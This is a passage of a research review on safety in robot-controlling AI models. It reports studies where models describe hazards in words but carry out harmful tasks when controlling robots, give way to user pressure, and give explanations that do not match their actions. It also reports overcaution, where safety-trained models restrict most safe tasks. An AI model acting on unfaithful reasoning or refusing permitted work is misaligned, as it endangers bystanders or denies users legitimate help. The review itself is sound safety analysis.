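It is less clear whether the VLAs had lost their safety knowledge or were failing to use it. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to judge tasks before they reached the robot. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93 per cent of the dangers to people, but none of the threats to property. It also flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category as unsafe. They infer that vision-language models contain part of the necessary knowledge, and hypothesise that training on actions suppresses it, bypasses it or leaves it unused. That is plausible, but the judge was a different model from those inside the VLAs, which may have had less safety knowledge even before that training.

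*Actions as Language* (2025) favours the explanation that training erodes what a model knows. It argues that the usual training overfits VLAs to robot data and sacrifices their original reasoning ability. It proposes describing robot actions in words, so that the new data resemble what the model already knows. Asking the same model the same safety questions before and after it learned to move a robot would provide more direct evidence.

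### Whether the stated reasoning controls the movement

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

One study examined models that plan paths for self-driving cars. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning of a model called Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often predicted better paths even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse, so better paths were poor evidence of better reasoning.

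Foutter and colleagues then checked whether explanations were consistent from start to finish. Each explanation from their own model consists of a scene description, a reason for a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre. Five checks tested whether the description fits the camera image, whether each part follows from the one before, and whether the predicted path fits the reason and the manoeuvre. After supervised training alone, only 27.7 per cent of the model's explanations for about 20,000 unseen scenes from Germany were consistent throughout. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the consistency. On a sample of 100 explanations, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check.

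Consistency does not prove that the words cause the movement, because a model could settle on a movement and produce a matching explanation separately. A causal test would change the explanation and observe whether the movement follows. In symbols, it compares the model's usual actions with

p(a | do(z = z′), o),

where a is the action, o is what the cameras see, and do(z = z′) means that the researcher has overwritten the explanation z with a different one, z′. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right even though the images still favour going straight. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training objective and use the consistency checks instead. They acknowledge that a faithful model must pass these checks but an unfaithful one could pass them too.

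*Fast ECoT* (2025) comes closer to a causal test, using simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers cut the model's reasoning short after each step, made it act immediately, and measured how much that action differed from the one it chose after full reasoning. The difference was notably small even when the model had not reasoned at all. They attribute this to the model being built on OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. In a faster variant that doesn't keep reasoning and movement synchronized, actions generally depended even less on the reasoning.

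### Training words and movements to agree

Some disagreement between a VLA's words and its movements comes from how developers train it. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes networks whose language and movement outputs never learn from the same robot observation, so the model may predict "left" in words while the arm goes right. The paper's method converts each demonstrated movement into a phrase and trains both outputs on the same observation. The paper reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots when this method is combined with a second technique that preserves the original model's knowledge.

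Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect inconsistencies, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. On the German scenes, this made 61.4 per cent of explanations consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but the average path error was about 4 per cent larger. They then edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, the accuracy-trained model's explanation was that it should slow down, but its predicted path sped up. The Pinocchio-trained model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6 per cent of scenes, against about 4.5 per cent for each of the others. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but it amounts to five scenes against three. The tests also scored only predicted paths, without driving a car, so errors could not build up.

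In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) used data from a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. Their system generated several subtask descriptions, each paired with a movement, scored how well each pair matched, and trained the planner to prefer the best match. The movement error was almost the same as after ordinary supervised training (0.163 compared with 0.164), while the descriptions became less like those people had written. Neither measure directly shows whether words and movements agreed more. The controller's error was only slightly lower with human-written subtasks, at 0.158, so the quality of the words made little difference to the movement on this measure.

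Their training changed only the planner, which shows why agreement between plan and action is not enough. If the arm tends to swing the cup over the child, the planner might learn to write "swing the cup over the child". The description would be honest, but the child would be no safer. *RoboAlign* (2026), which also aligns a language model with robot actions, warns that using unsafe movements in this alignment could bias VLAs towards unsafe actions. *Do What You Say* (2025) works in the opposite direction, checking the robot's actions against its plan while it runs. This suits the tea robot better, as long as the plan is good and the checker can predict where the cup will go.

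Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, redesign the connection between planner and controller. Their target is "language ignorance", in which a policy does whatever the scene suggests and disregards the instruction. In the extreme case,

I(L; a | o, q) = 0,

which means that once we know the images o and the state of the robot's body q, the instruction L tells us nothing more about the action a. In their design, the controller never receives the instruction itself. It receives a goal that another module has matched to a particular object in the room. If several objects match, the robot asks which one the person means. The rate of asking when an instruction was ambiguous rose from 9 to 81 per cent, and performance under changes to the robot's setup rose from 30.3 to 71.5 per cent.

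Most of the gains remained when Darabi and Trivedi replaced the language-model planner with a simple template, so the connection seems to matter more than how capable the planner is. But the controller still receives the camera images, so it can still take visual shortcuts. A goal such as "the blue cup" also has no obvious place for a constraint such as "but not over the child".

### What an audit of the evidence found

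*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 105 papers on embodied agents that use language and compares what each paper claimed language contributed with the evidence for that contribution.

| Evidence reported | Papers out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Changing the language-based part changes behaviour | 97 |
| A comparison addresses the main alternative explanation | 85 |
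| Someone or something checks the content against the actual scene or its physical limits | 76 |
| An observed outcome leads to a revision that changes a later attempt | 30 |

Most of the papers therefore test whether language matters, but far fewer show a robot observing what happened and acting differently as a result, as a tea robot must when the toddler moves. The numbers describe only this collection of papers, because Guo and colleagues selected papers with a traceable route from language to behaviour, and one author led the coding.

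They also identify four ways researchers overstate their evidence. A plan may be readable but inaccurate or unused. A revised plan may not change what the robot does. Success at a task may come from better vision or motor control, so it does not show that language helped. Finally, feeding language directly into the action model does not prove that the robot relies on it more. Statler, one system they discuss, can update its written record of the world after attempting an action without checking that it worked. A tea robot built that way could drop the cup and still record that it is on the counter.

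By this standard, Chen and colleagues have shown that VLAs trained only on safe tasks will carry out dangerous ones, but not that the training erased the models' safety knowledge. Foutter and colleagues have shown that training can make explanations more consistent, but not that the explanations control the car. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* reports gains in task performance, which are weaker evidence about safety.

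### One model or separate layers

In an end-to-end VLA, the network that moves the arm also receives the instruction and the camera image of the toddler. Details aren't lost by reducing them to a short sentence, and the network can learn its own internal representations instead of relying on a boundary set by an engineer. This is the main argument for using a single model. *HazardArena* weakens that argument, because its four VLAs all had this direct connection and still carried out dangerous instructions.

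Separate layers let people read the plan, correct it and test each part. Developers can also leave the planner's language model unchanged while they train the controller, so this training cannot erode the model's judgement. But they have to deal with plans that are out of date or too vague. As one remedy, the planner could also send a constraint, such as "keep the cup at least one metre from the child", to a safety filter like those used in constrained training. This would work for values that engineers can express as distances, speeds or forces, as long as the planner detects the child.

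*ThinkAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course. It rewards a language model for plans that reach the goal and match a suitable path, then compresses each plan into a numerical form that guides a separate action model. The compressed plan might carry details that a sentence would omit, but people cannot read it, which removes much of the benefit of having layers.

Current evidence suggests that separate layers with an enforced limit between them are safer for handling hot tea, mainly because the limit doesn't depend on the policy having learned the right behavior. The evidence is indirect, though, because the studies use different models, data and robots.

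### An experiment that could decide

A fair comparison would use two robots built from the same vision-language model, with the same demonstrations, cameras and body. One would run an end-to-end VLA that writes a short plan before moving. The other would run a separate planner and controller with about the same combined size as the VLA. Neither would have an added safety filter, because a filter could hide the difference between them.

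Each pair of scenes would have a child-sized mannequin beside the route in one scene and a stack of cushions of the same size and shape in the other. A robot that only avoids obstacles would treat the two alike, so if a robot kept farther from the mannequin, that would show it was using the meaning of what it saw. Some scenes would include hazards absent from the robot's training, such as a visitor on crutches.

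For each delivery, the researchers would record whether the model recognises the danger when asked, whether its plan avoids the danger, and how close the cup comes. They would ask the original vision-language model the same questions to find out whether training had weakened the model's judgement. They would also replace "go around the child" with "go straight" in simulation, and move the mannequin after the robot had made its plan.

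If the layered robot kept clear of unfamiliar hazards and the end-to-end robot did not, that would favour a separate planner. If the layered robot wrote better plans but brought the cup closer to the mannequin, the connection between its layers would be the weak point, and the single model would be the better choice. If someone rewrote a robot's plan and its path stayed the same, the robot would not be using the plan, so reading the plan would not protect the family. Reliably distinguishing a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent takes about 700 deliveries by each. Most of these would have to be simulated, with the rest made by real robots carrying lukewarm water.

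## When following the instruction is itself the danger

A robot that follows its plan perfectly is only as safe as the plan, which starts from a person's instruction. Researchers have no settled definition of "intent safety". *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, treats keeping to the user's intent over long tasks as part of safety. By contrast, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system can harm people by faithfully serving their intent. Here, intent safety means acting safely when the intent behind an instruction is unclear, incomplete, harmful, or harmless but dangerous to carry out in the situation.

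### Four ways to go wrong

Each of these can happen in the tea household:

- The robot misreads the intent. Two mugs stand on the counter, one full of tea and one full of descaler, and the robot takes the grandparent the wrong one.
- The instruction leaves out what the person takes for granted. "Bring the tea quickly" doesn't mention keeping it away from the toddler, because no adult would need telling.
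- The intent is harmful. A relative who is tired of the grandparent getting up at night tells the robot to put the walking frame out of reach.
- The intent is harmless, but the situation makes the act dangerous. The adult, working in the next room, asks the robot to leave the tea on the low table, unaware that the toddler has woken up and come downstairs.

When a condition is merely unstated, the person already knows the relevant facts, but in a dangerous situation they are missing one. An adult who can see the toddler would agree at once that the tea must stay clear of the child, while one who thinks the toddler is asleep would first need to learn that the child is awake.

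The first four approaches cover these cases unevenly.

| | Inferring what people want | Written rules | Constrained training | Mutual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | Helps most | Can tell the robot to ask | Limits some of the damage | Lets the person spot the mistake early |
| Unstated condition | Helps if past behaviour revealed it | Help if somebody wrote it down | Helps if training penalised the hazard | Helps if the robot explains the drawbacks of its plan |
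| Harmful intent | Can make the robot better at the harm | Can forbid the act | Blocks only the harms it counts as costs | May alert other people |
| Dangerous situation | Helps little, since the person has not reacted to the danger | Help if the robot sees the danger | Helps if training penalised the hazard | Lets the robot report what the person has missed |

Inference fails most clearly when the person giving the instruction intends harm. A reward-learning robot estimates what the person wants and then pursues it. If it infers that the relative wants the grandparent to stay in bed, it may also remove the walking stick without being told to. A robot worse at inference would have left the stick where it was. Deferring to the relative doesn't help either, because they will just confirm the order.

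Inference still provides useful evidence. "Put the walking frame in the cupboard" is an ordinary request while the grandparent is in hospital, and the robot has to work out whether that is the case. But something other than the relative's wishes has to determine what the robot then does. A written rule can do that. SafeVLA's training constraints could not, because they cover collisions and damage, and a robot can put away a walking frame without causing either.

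### Asking for help

A robot that cannot tell which mug the adult means should ask. But nobody will want a robot that asks about everything, so it needs a way to judge when it is unsure enough to ask. A language model's own confidence is a poor guide, because these models can be confidently wrong. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) correct for this with KnowNo, a method that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

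The planner writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence, f, in that option. Using letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

Next, developers collect N example situations in which they know what the person wanted. For each example they calculate a score,

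κᵢ = 1 − f(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the option the person wanted in example i. A high score means the model gave the right option little credit. The developers choose an error allowance ε and set the threshold q̂ to the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option y for which f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

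With 19 examples and an error allowance of 15 per cent, k is 20 × 0.85 = 17. Suppose the 17th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If it gives the left mug 0.55 and the right mug 0.35, it keeps both and asks which one the adult meant. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, it keeps only the left mug and picks it up.

The method works because the new situation's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked, provided the situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples. The score therefore falls among the lowest 17 at least 85 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, the set includes the option the person wanted.

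This holds however bad the model is, but the robot has to ask for help more often with a worse one. In a test with kitchen tasks, the robot needed help 67 per cent of the time with one of Google's models and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5 to meet the same target.

The 85 per cent is an average over all the sets of examples that developers might have collected. With only 19 examples, about one set in nine would give a true rate below 75 per cent. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold to be 99 per cent sure of reaching the target with their particular set.

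On a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo led to a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, against a target of 85 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when the robot never asked for help. The robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A simpler method that added up the model's raw confidences needed help in 81 per cent of trials to plan equally well. Longer tasks involve more questions. A robot arm sorting several food items according to a person's tastes asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

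### An intended option can be an unsafe one

KnowNo guarantees that the intended option is in the set at the chosen rate, but not that this option is safe. Suppose the adult says "quickly" and the robot is 90 per cent sure this means the short route past the toddler. The other options share the remaining 10 per cent, so none reaches 0.25, and the robot takes the short route without asking. It has probably understood the adult correctly. Even if it had asked, an adult who thought the toddler was upstairs might have chosen the same route.

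The kitchen tests included dangerous options, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave when a plastic one stood beside it. But the person wanted the plastic bowl, so the intended option was also the safe one.

Developers could label their examples with the safe option instead of the intended one. The guarantee would then cover safety, but it would need far more data. A useful threshold requires the number of examples, N, to be at least (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the error allowance. Nineteen examples are just enough for an allowance of 5 per cent. An allowance of one in a thousand, which is still high for scalds, requires 999, and with fewer the robot would have to ask every time. The new situation also has to resemble the examples, so deliveries recorded while the toddler was at nursery would not count.

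Ren and colleagues acknowledge two further conditions, that the planner's input text describes the relevant objects correctly and that the person answers the robot's questions faithfully. In the tea scene, the first condition fails if the text omits the toddler. The relative who wants the walking frame moved may not answer faithfully.

Later work has added options beyond acting and asking. *Introspective Planning* (2024), which Cui and colleagues cite alongside KnowNo, aims to match a robot's uncertainty to the task's actual ambiguity. Cui and colleagues test models on six possible responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or hand over to a person. For the tea, proceeding with precautions is usually right.

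### Harmful requests

If the intent is harmful, the robot should refuse. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked four chatbots which of 31 harmful robot tasks were acceptable (*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024). HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid, which is close to what the relative wants done with the walking frame.

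Azeem and colleagues use a standard from aviation, where a single dangerous failure in an early test is reason to stop and investigate. By that standard, all four chatbots were unsafe for general use on a robot. The chatbots date from December 2023, each prompt ran once and no robot moved, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. All four chatbots rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but two of them accepted an example of it, photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

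Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, found a similar pattern in a simulated home. They described each of 100 hazards at four levels of abstraction, from "causing harm to property" down to putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on. An agent called ReAct refused 48 per cent of the most abstract requests but 19 per cent of the most concrete. People usually give robots concrete instructions, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

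The main part of Yin and colleagues' benchmark has 300 detailed hazardous tasks and 300 similar safe ones. They tested nine agent designs, all running on GPT-4. The best refused 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks, and most refused none. One agent, ProgPrompt, refused 7 per cent of the hazardous tasks and completed 51 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent of the safe ones.

Yin and colleagues attribute some agents' low rate of harm mainly to bad planning. They assume that an agent completes a fraction θ of the safe tasks it attempts and θ(1 − α) of the hazardous ones, where α is the chance that it notices the danger and deliberately fails. If an agent completes 60 per cent of the safe tasks and 45 per cent of the hazardous ones, α is 0.25. It fails 15 per cent of the hazardous tasks on purpose and another 40 per cent through bad planning. The protection that bad planning gives will disappear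 as planners improve.

Yin and colleagues also conclude that changing the language model makes little difference to safety, but *SafeMind* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. With GPT-4o in place of GPT-4, one agent design refused 12.7 per cent of the detailed hazardous tasks, compared with 5 per cent in the original study, and another refused 37 per cent, compared with none. Both rates are still low for a household robot.

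Refusing harmful requests does not prevent discrimination, because a harmless request can also lead to it. Azeem and colleagues had two older language models complete sentences that a robot might use to make decisions. When the robot needed someone to help cook dinner, GPT-3.5 almost always preferred a non-disabled person, whatever the other person's disability. Mistral 7B chose a sad expression for a robot meeting an elderly person. A grandparent greeted this way every morning might find it hurtful.

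### What newer models do with a robot arm

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five harmful instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a can of compressed air on a burner. When a user asked in text how to do these things, the models refused 73 per cent of the time. When they controlled a simulated robot by commanding the position of its grippers, they refused 19 per cent of the time. Six of them then controlled a real two-armed robot in the same way and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

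Missing information doesn't fully explain the drop. In simulation, Sun and colleagues also gave the models a list naming the objects on the table, and the models still never refused the burner task, the toaster task or a third task of putting a power bank in water. In recordings from the real robot, some models misidentified the object, while others named it correctly but didn't work out what would happen. The models didn't mention pressure, explosion or fire in any of the 174 burner runs where they complied, although the same models raise these dangers in text.

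Many refusals had a fragile basis. One task told the robot to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. That is a good reason to stop, but it would no longer apply once the model confidently identified the object as a doll.

Sun and colleagues used one wording per task, so their percentages could change considerably with other instructions. They also used little or no adversarial prompting. People can deliberately defeat a robot's safeguards, so refusal rates for plain requests may overstate how well those safeguards work against someone determined to cause harm.

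*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studies harmless instructions in dangerous scenes, a situation closer to the tea household. In one of its eleven tasks, a family member asks the robot to move a knife because they need the chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Each task appears in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The information that reveals the hazard is available in all six.

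Across six models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator. The rise occurred in all eleven tasks but came from the three models whose weights are publicly available. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 per cent. The three closed models showed no measurable change, and the two made by OpenAI stayed at or below 10 per cent.

Sun and colleagues' results look different from Alt's, because every model they tested was closed and every one refused less often when controlling a robot. But Sun and colleagues count refusals, while Alt counts completed unsafe actions. Alt's robots also have ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", and a command for speaking to the operator, which may make it easier to object. Nobody has tested whether that explains the difference.

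In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. Models also gave way to pressure from the user, about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. When a model declined, a scripted operator reassured it, then claimed authority, then complained about the delay, without adding any information about the hazard. In the tea scene, the operator would be an adult who is late for a meeting and calls out, "It's fine, I do it every day."

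### The cost of refusing too much

A robot could avoid carrying out harmful requests by refusing all requests, so a test of refusal also needs to include safe tasks. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 check each planned step and stop the robot if the step seemed unsafe. The check caught some hazardous actions but also rejected many safe tasks. Alt reports signs of overcaution in the safest models.

Cui and colleagues measured both kinds of error. The results below are for their longer tasks, in which a model sees two to eight images of a robot at work and chooses the next response. A decision counts as fully correct only if the model also identifies the risk and proposes a workable action.

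| Model | Fully correct | Accepted a harmful request | Left out a necessary intervention | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain 2.0, 7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B, after safety training | 27.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

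RoboBrain, a model designed for robots, hardly ever restricted a safe task, but only because it went ahead with almost everything. Safety training removed the small Qwen model's dangerous errors but also made it restrict nearly three-quarters of the safe tasks. The trained model also gave up too early more often, handing 56 per cent of recoverable failures to a person, up from 7 per cent before training.

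Even the leading models had trouble with precautions. When GPT-6 Astra correctly decided that a task needed them and identified the risk, its plan for handling that risk was still inadequate 27 per cent of the time. The images were computer-generated, and no robot carried out the tasks. Another model graded the answers, though its grades agreed with those of human experts about 93 per cent of the time.

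Researchers don't agree on what counts as needless caution, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) rates responses to harmless requests from 1 to 5 and counts only explicit refusals, rated 4 or 5, as over-refusals. Demanding unnecessary confirmation gets a 3, so a robot could ask a nurse to confirm every cup of water and still have an over-refusal rate of zero. Cui and colleagues would count each of those questions as an error.

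### Does serving people's intent erode their agency?

So far the problem has been that an intention can be misread, incomplete, harmful or ill-informed. Mitelut and colleagues argue that the machine can also change the intention. What people want depends partly on their surroundings, including the machines they use, so a system that aims to satisfy people's intentions can succeed by changing the world or by changing what they want. A person with fewer and more predictable wishes is easier to satisfy, so the system will tend to push people toward such wishes, even if it never seeks power for itself. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

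In the tea household, a grandparent used to make tea every afternoon, but now the robot brings it before being asked. A year later, the robot has satisfied the grandparent's every wish, but the grandparent no longer wants to walk to the kitchen and perhaps no longer can.

Mitelut and colleagues support the argument with simulations of people who receive recommendations from a truthful, non-coercive system. Small random biases grew over repeated interactions. The system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose requiring systems to preserve human agency, meaning people's lasting control over their own lives, as an objective separate from satisfying intent. They also suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence values.

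One reply is that intent already includes agency, since nobody who asks for tea intends to lose the ability to make it. A robot that fully understood the grandparent would therefore try to preserve that ability. Mitelut and colleagues answer that agency has to be a separate and primary goal. They have a point, because the robot learns what the grandparent wants from behaviour that it has influenced. After a year of deliveries, the grandparent will seem to like being waited on.

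They also discuss the objection that nobody could compute the effects on everyone's agency. This is a serious problem for a system used by millions, but less so in one house, where the family could notice that the grandparent has stopped going into the kitchen. They also consider the objection that protecting agency is unrealistic because it would hold back AI. Even if that is true, the loss of agency could still be harmful.

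The weakest part of the argument is the claim that systems will *converge* on reducing agency. Convergence requires a system that optimises people's satisfaction over a long period and can influence what they want. A tea robot that treats each delivery as a separate task gains nothing by changing what a person will want tomorrow. Mitelut and colleagues say they are concerned with superhuman systems, and their simulations are very simple. The grandparent could still lose the habit of walking to the kitchen because the robot is convenient, even if the robot has no incentive to cause this.

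A robot that refused to bring the grandparent tea, to make them walk, would override their choice in order to preserve their ability to choose. It would be better to offer to carry the tray while the grandparent makes the tea. Needless refusals take the most choice away from people who can't do the task themselves.

### What a rule for intent safety must specify

The rule must first specify whose intent counts for which decisions. The adult can decide which tea to make and how fast the robot moves through an empty room, but cannot accept a burn on the toddler's behalf. The grandparent can cancel the delivery, since it is the grandparent's tea. Neither can authorise the robot to take away the other's means of getting around.

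A framework also has to specify what evidence the robot should use and when it should check again. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came after it had started the task. In 11 of those, the warning sign was already legible in the first image. Models seem to check for danger once and rarely check again, which is unsafe when a toddler could crawl into the robot's path at any moment.

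A robot should ask before acting when an instruction may cause harm, as well as when the intent is unclear. Suppose a scald is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, and the short route carries a 1 per cent risk of a scald. If asking would prevent the scald, the expected harm avoided is ten times the harm of interrupting, even when the robot is certain which route the adult means. The robot has to include what the adult may not know in its question: "The toddler is on the mat. Shall I go round?" The rule should also specify which answers can change what the robot does. "She's in her cot now" can, because it is new information that the robot can check, but "It's my decision" gives the robot no such information.

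A robot should refuse an instruction when its aim is harmful, or when the aim is harmless but the robot has no safe way to achieve it. Before refusing to put the tea on the low table, the robot should look for a high shelf. Alt built versions of ten tasks that include a safe alternative like this, and found that models chose it less often when controlling a robot than in chat.

Finally, the rule has to define how a robot can safely refuse mid-movement. An arm that has not yet picked up the knife can return to a resting position, as in the refusals Chen and colleagues used for training. A robot already holding a full cup above the toddler needs a different movement, because the direct way back may also pass over the child. It should keep the cup level, move it clear of the child by the shortest safe path, put it down out of reach, and only then tell the adult why it stopped. If it can't do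 that reliably, it should call for help while holding the cup as far from the child as it can.

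## Whether shared values lead people to rely on a robot appropriately

When a robot carrying a full cup of tea stops and calls for help, an adult has to come. An adult who trusts the robot too much may be out in the garden when it calls, and one who trusts it too little would never have let it carry the tea.

Researchers on value alignment often assume that people will trust a robot that shares their values, and will work better with it as a result. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that nobody had properly tested this assumption. It combines the claim that sharing a person's values raises their trust with the claim that this trust is warranted. Researchers can check the first by asking people, but the second also depends on what the robot can do and whether those values were good ones to share.

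### A game about health and time

The main evidence on the first claim comes from *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), in which 54 students played a computer game about a soldier searching 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each search, a drone estimates the chance that a gunman is inside, and a software adviser, acting as the robot teammate, recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. The player makes the final decision. Sending the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, while going in without it means losing 5 points of health if a gunman is there.

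The adviser scores each option by

R = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost),

where w is the weight on health. Suppose an injury and a delay each cost 10 points and the chance of a gunman is 60 per cent. At w = 0.5, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 3 and waiting costs 5, so the adviser recommends going in. A player with w = 0.7 compares 4.2 with 3 and wants the armoured robot.

Each student played three missions, one with each type of adviser:

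- The non-learner used fixed weights and assumed that the player shared them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the player's weights and used them to predict the player's trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own weights.
- The adaptive learner adopted the player's estimated weights as its own.

The two learners used inverse reinforcement learning with an added term for trust. They assumed that a player follows a recommendation with probability

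P(follow) = t + (1 − t) · q.

Here t is the player's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability, given by the Boltzmann formula, that the player would have chosen the same action unaided. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution with an average of α/(α + β). α rises if a recommendation turns out at least as well for the player as the alternative would have, and β rises otherwise. Suppose both start at 2, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 2 to β. Three successes raise average trust from 0.5 to 0.71, and one failure then lowers it to 0.56.

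The formula implies that a robot learns little from people who already trust it. Suppose a cautious player would choose the recommended action unaided 20 per cent of the time and a hasty player 80 per cent. When trust is 0.2, they follow the advice 36 and 84 per cent of the time, so following it is good evidence of haste. When trust is 0.9, the figures are 92 and 98 per cent, so following it is hardly evidence of either. A tea robot could therefore conclude that an adult agrees with its advice when the adult is only deferring to it.

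### When adapting to the person raised trust

In the first experiment, with 30 people, the learners started from a good estimate of what players wanted, based on earlier players from the same population. In the second, with 24 people, the learners started with no information about what players wanted. The table compares the non-learner with the adaptive learner.

| Measure | Good starting estimate: non-learner | Good starting estimate: adaptive | No starting estimate: non-learner | No starting estimate: adaptive |
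|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

With a good starting estimate, adapting made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. The only significant effect was that players were less inclined to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive adviser seem less predictable.

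Without a starting estimate, the adaptive adviser earned significantly more trust and agreement than either of the others. Players also found the work less frustrating and thought they had performed better, but their actual performance did not differ significantly. The non-adaptive learner did about as badly as the non-learner, with an average trust of 0.45, so learning a player's values did little to increase trust unless the adviser acted on them.

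The first experiment compared advice based on a good average with advice tailored to each person. The students were similar enough that the average suited most of them, so the experiment does not show that values are irrelevant to trust. Similarly, a tea robot with sensible factory settings for homes with small children might gain little trust by learning one family's tastes. But families differ more than students at one university do, so a good average would be harder to find.

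This evidence comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. The human study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* has the same 24-person results as Bhat and Shi's second experiment. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied 12 engineering students and also found the highest trust in the adaptive adviser. The team was still collecting data at the time, so these students are probably among the 24.

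### Trust that builds up when little can go wrong

The 2024 paper also includes a simulation in which programs that follow the trust model act as the players. When each site had a 70 per cent chance of containing a gunman, trust fell sharply if the adviser's weights differed from the player's. When the chance was 30 per cent, the mismatch reduced trust much less. The human study only partly tested this prediction of the model, because the risk in that study was always fairly high, with gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites.

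If the prediction holds for real people, then while the toddler is at nursery, the adult in the tea household could come to trust a robot that has the wrong priorities.

In the simulation, too, shared values did not always produce trust. Trust was generally low when player and adviser were both extremely cautious. The simulated player judged the adviser by what actually happened, and the adviser's precautions against possible dangers usually turned out to be unnecessary. An adult who sees the robot take the long way round every morning may likewise come to think it overcautious, even if the adult also puts the child's safety first.

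### Was the trust warranted?

In the second experiment, trust rose by more than half without a clear gain in performance. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the game gave players enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whichever adviser they had. Only the adaptive adviser learned to recommend what players were going to do anyway, which may have reduced their workload and increased their trust. If so, players trusted it largely because it agreed with them.

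The studies cannot establish whether players were right to rely on the robot adviser. Yuan's scout game gave players a true ranking of the goals, but in these studies the player and the adviser each had their own reward function, and the researchers treated neither as the true one. The performance score weighted health and time by the preferences players stated before each mission, so a reckless player could trust a reckless adviser and still score well.

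Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a person's values may not be the best ones for the team's task. Only an imaginary soldier gets hurt in the game, but a tea robot that adopts a hurried adult's priorities endangers the toddler.

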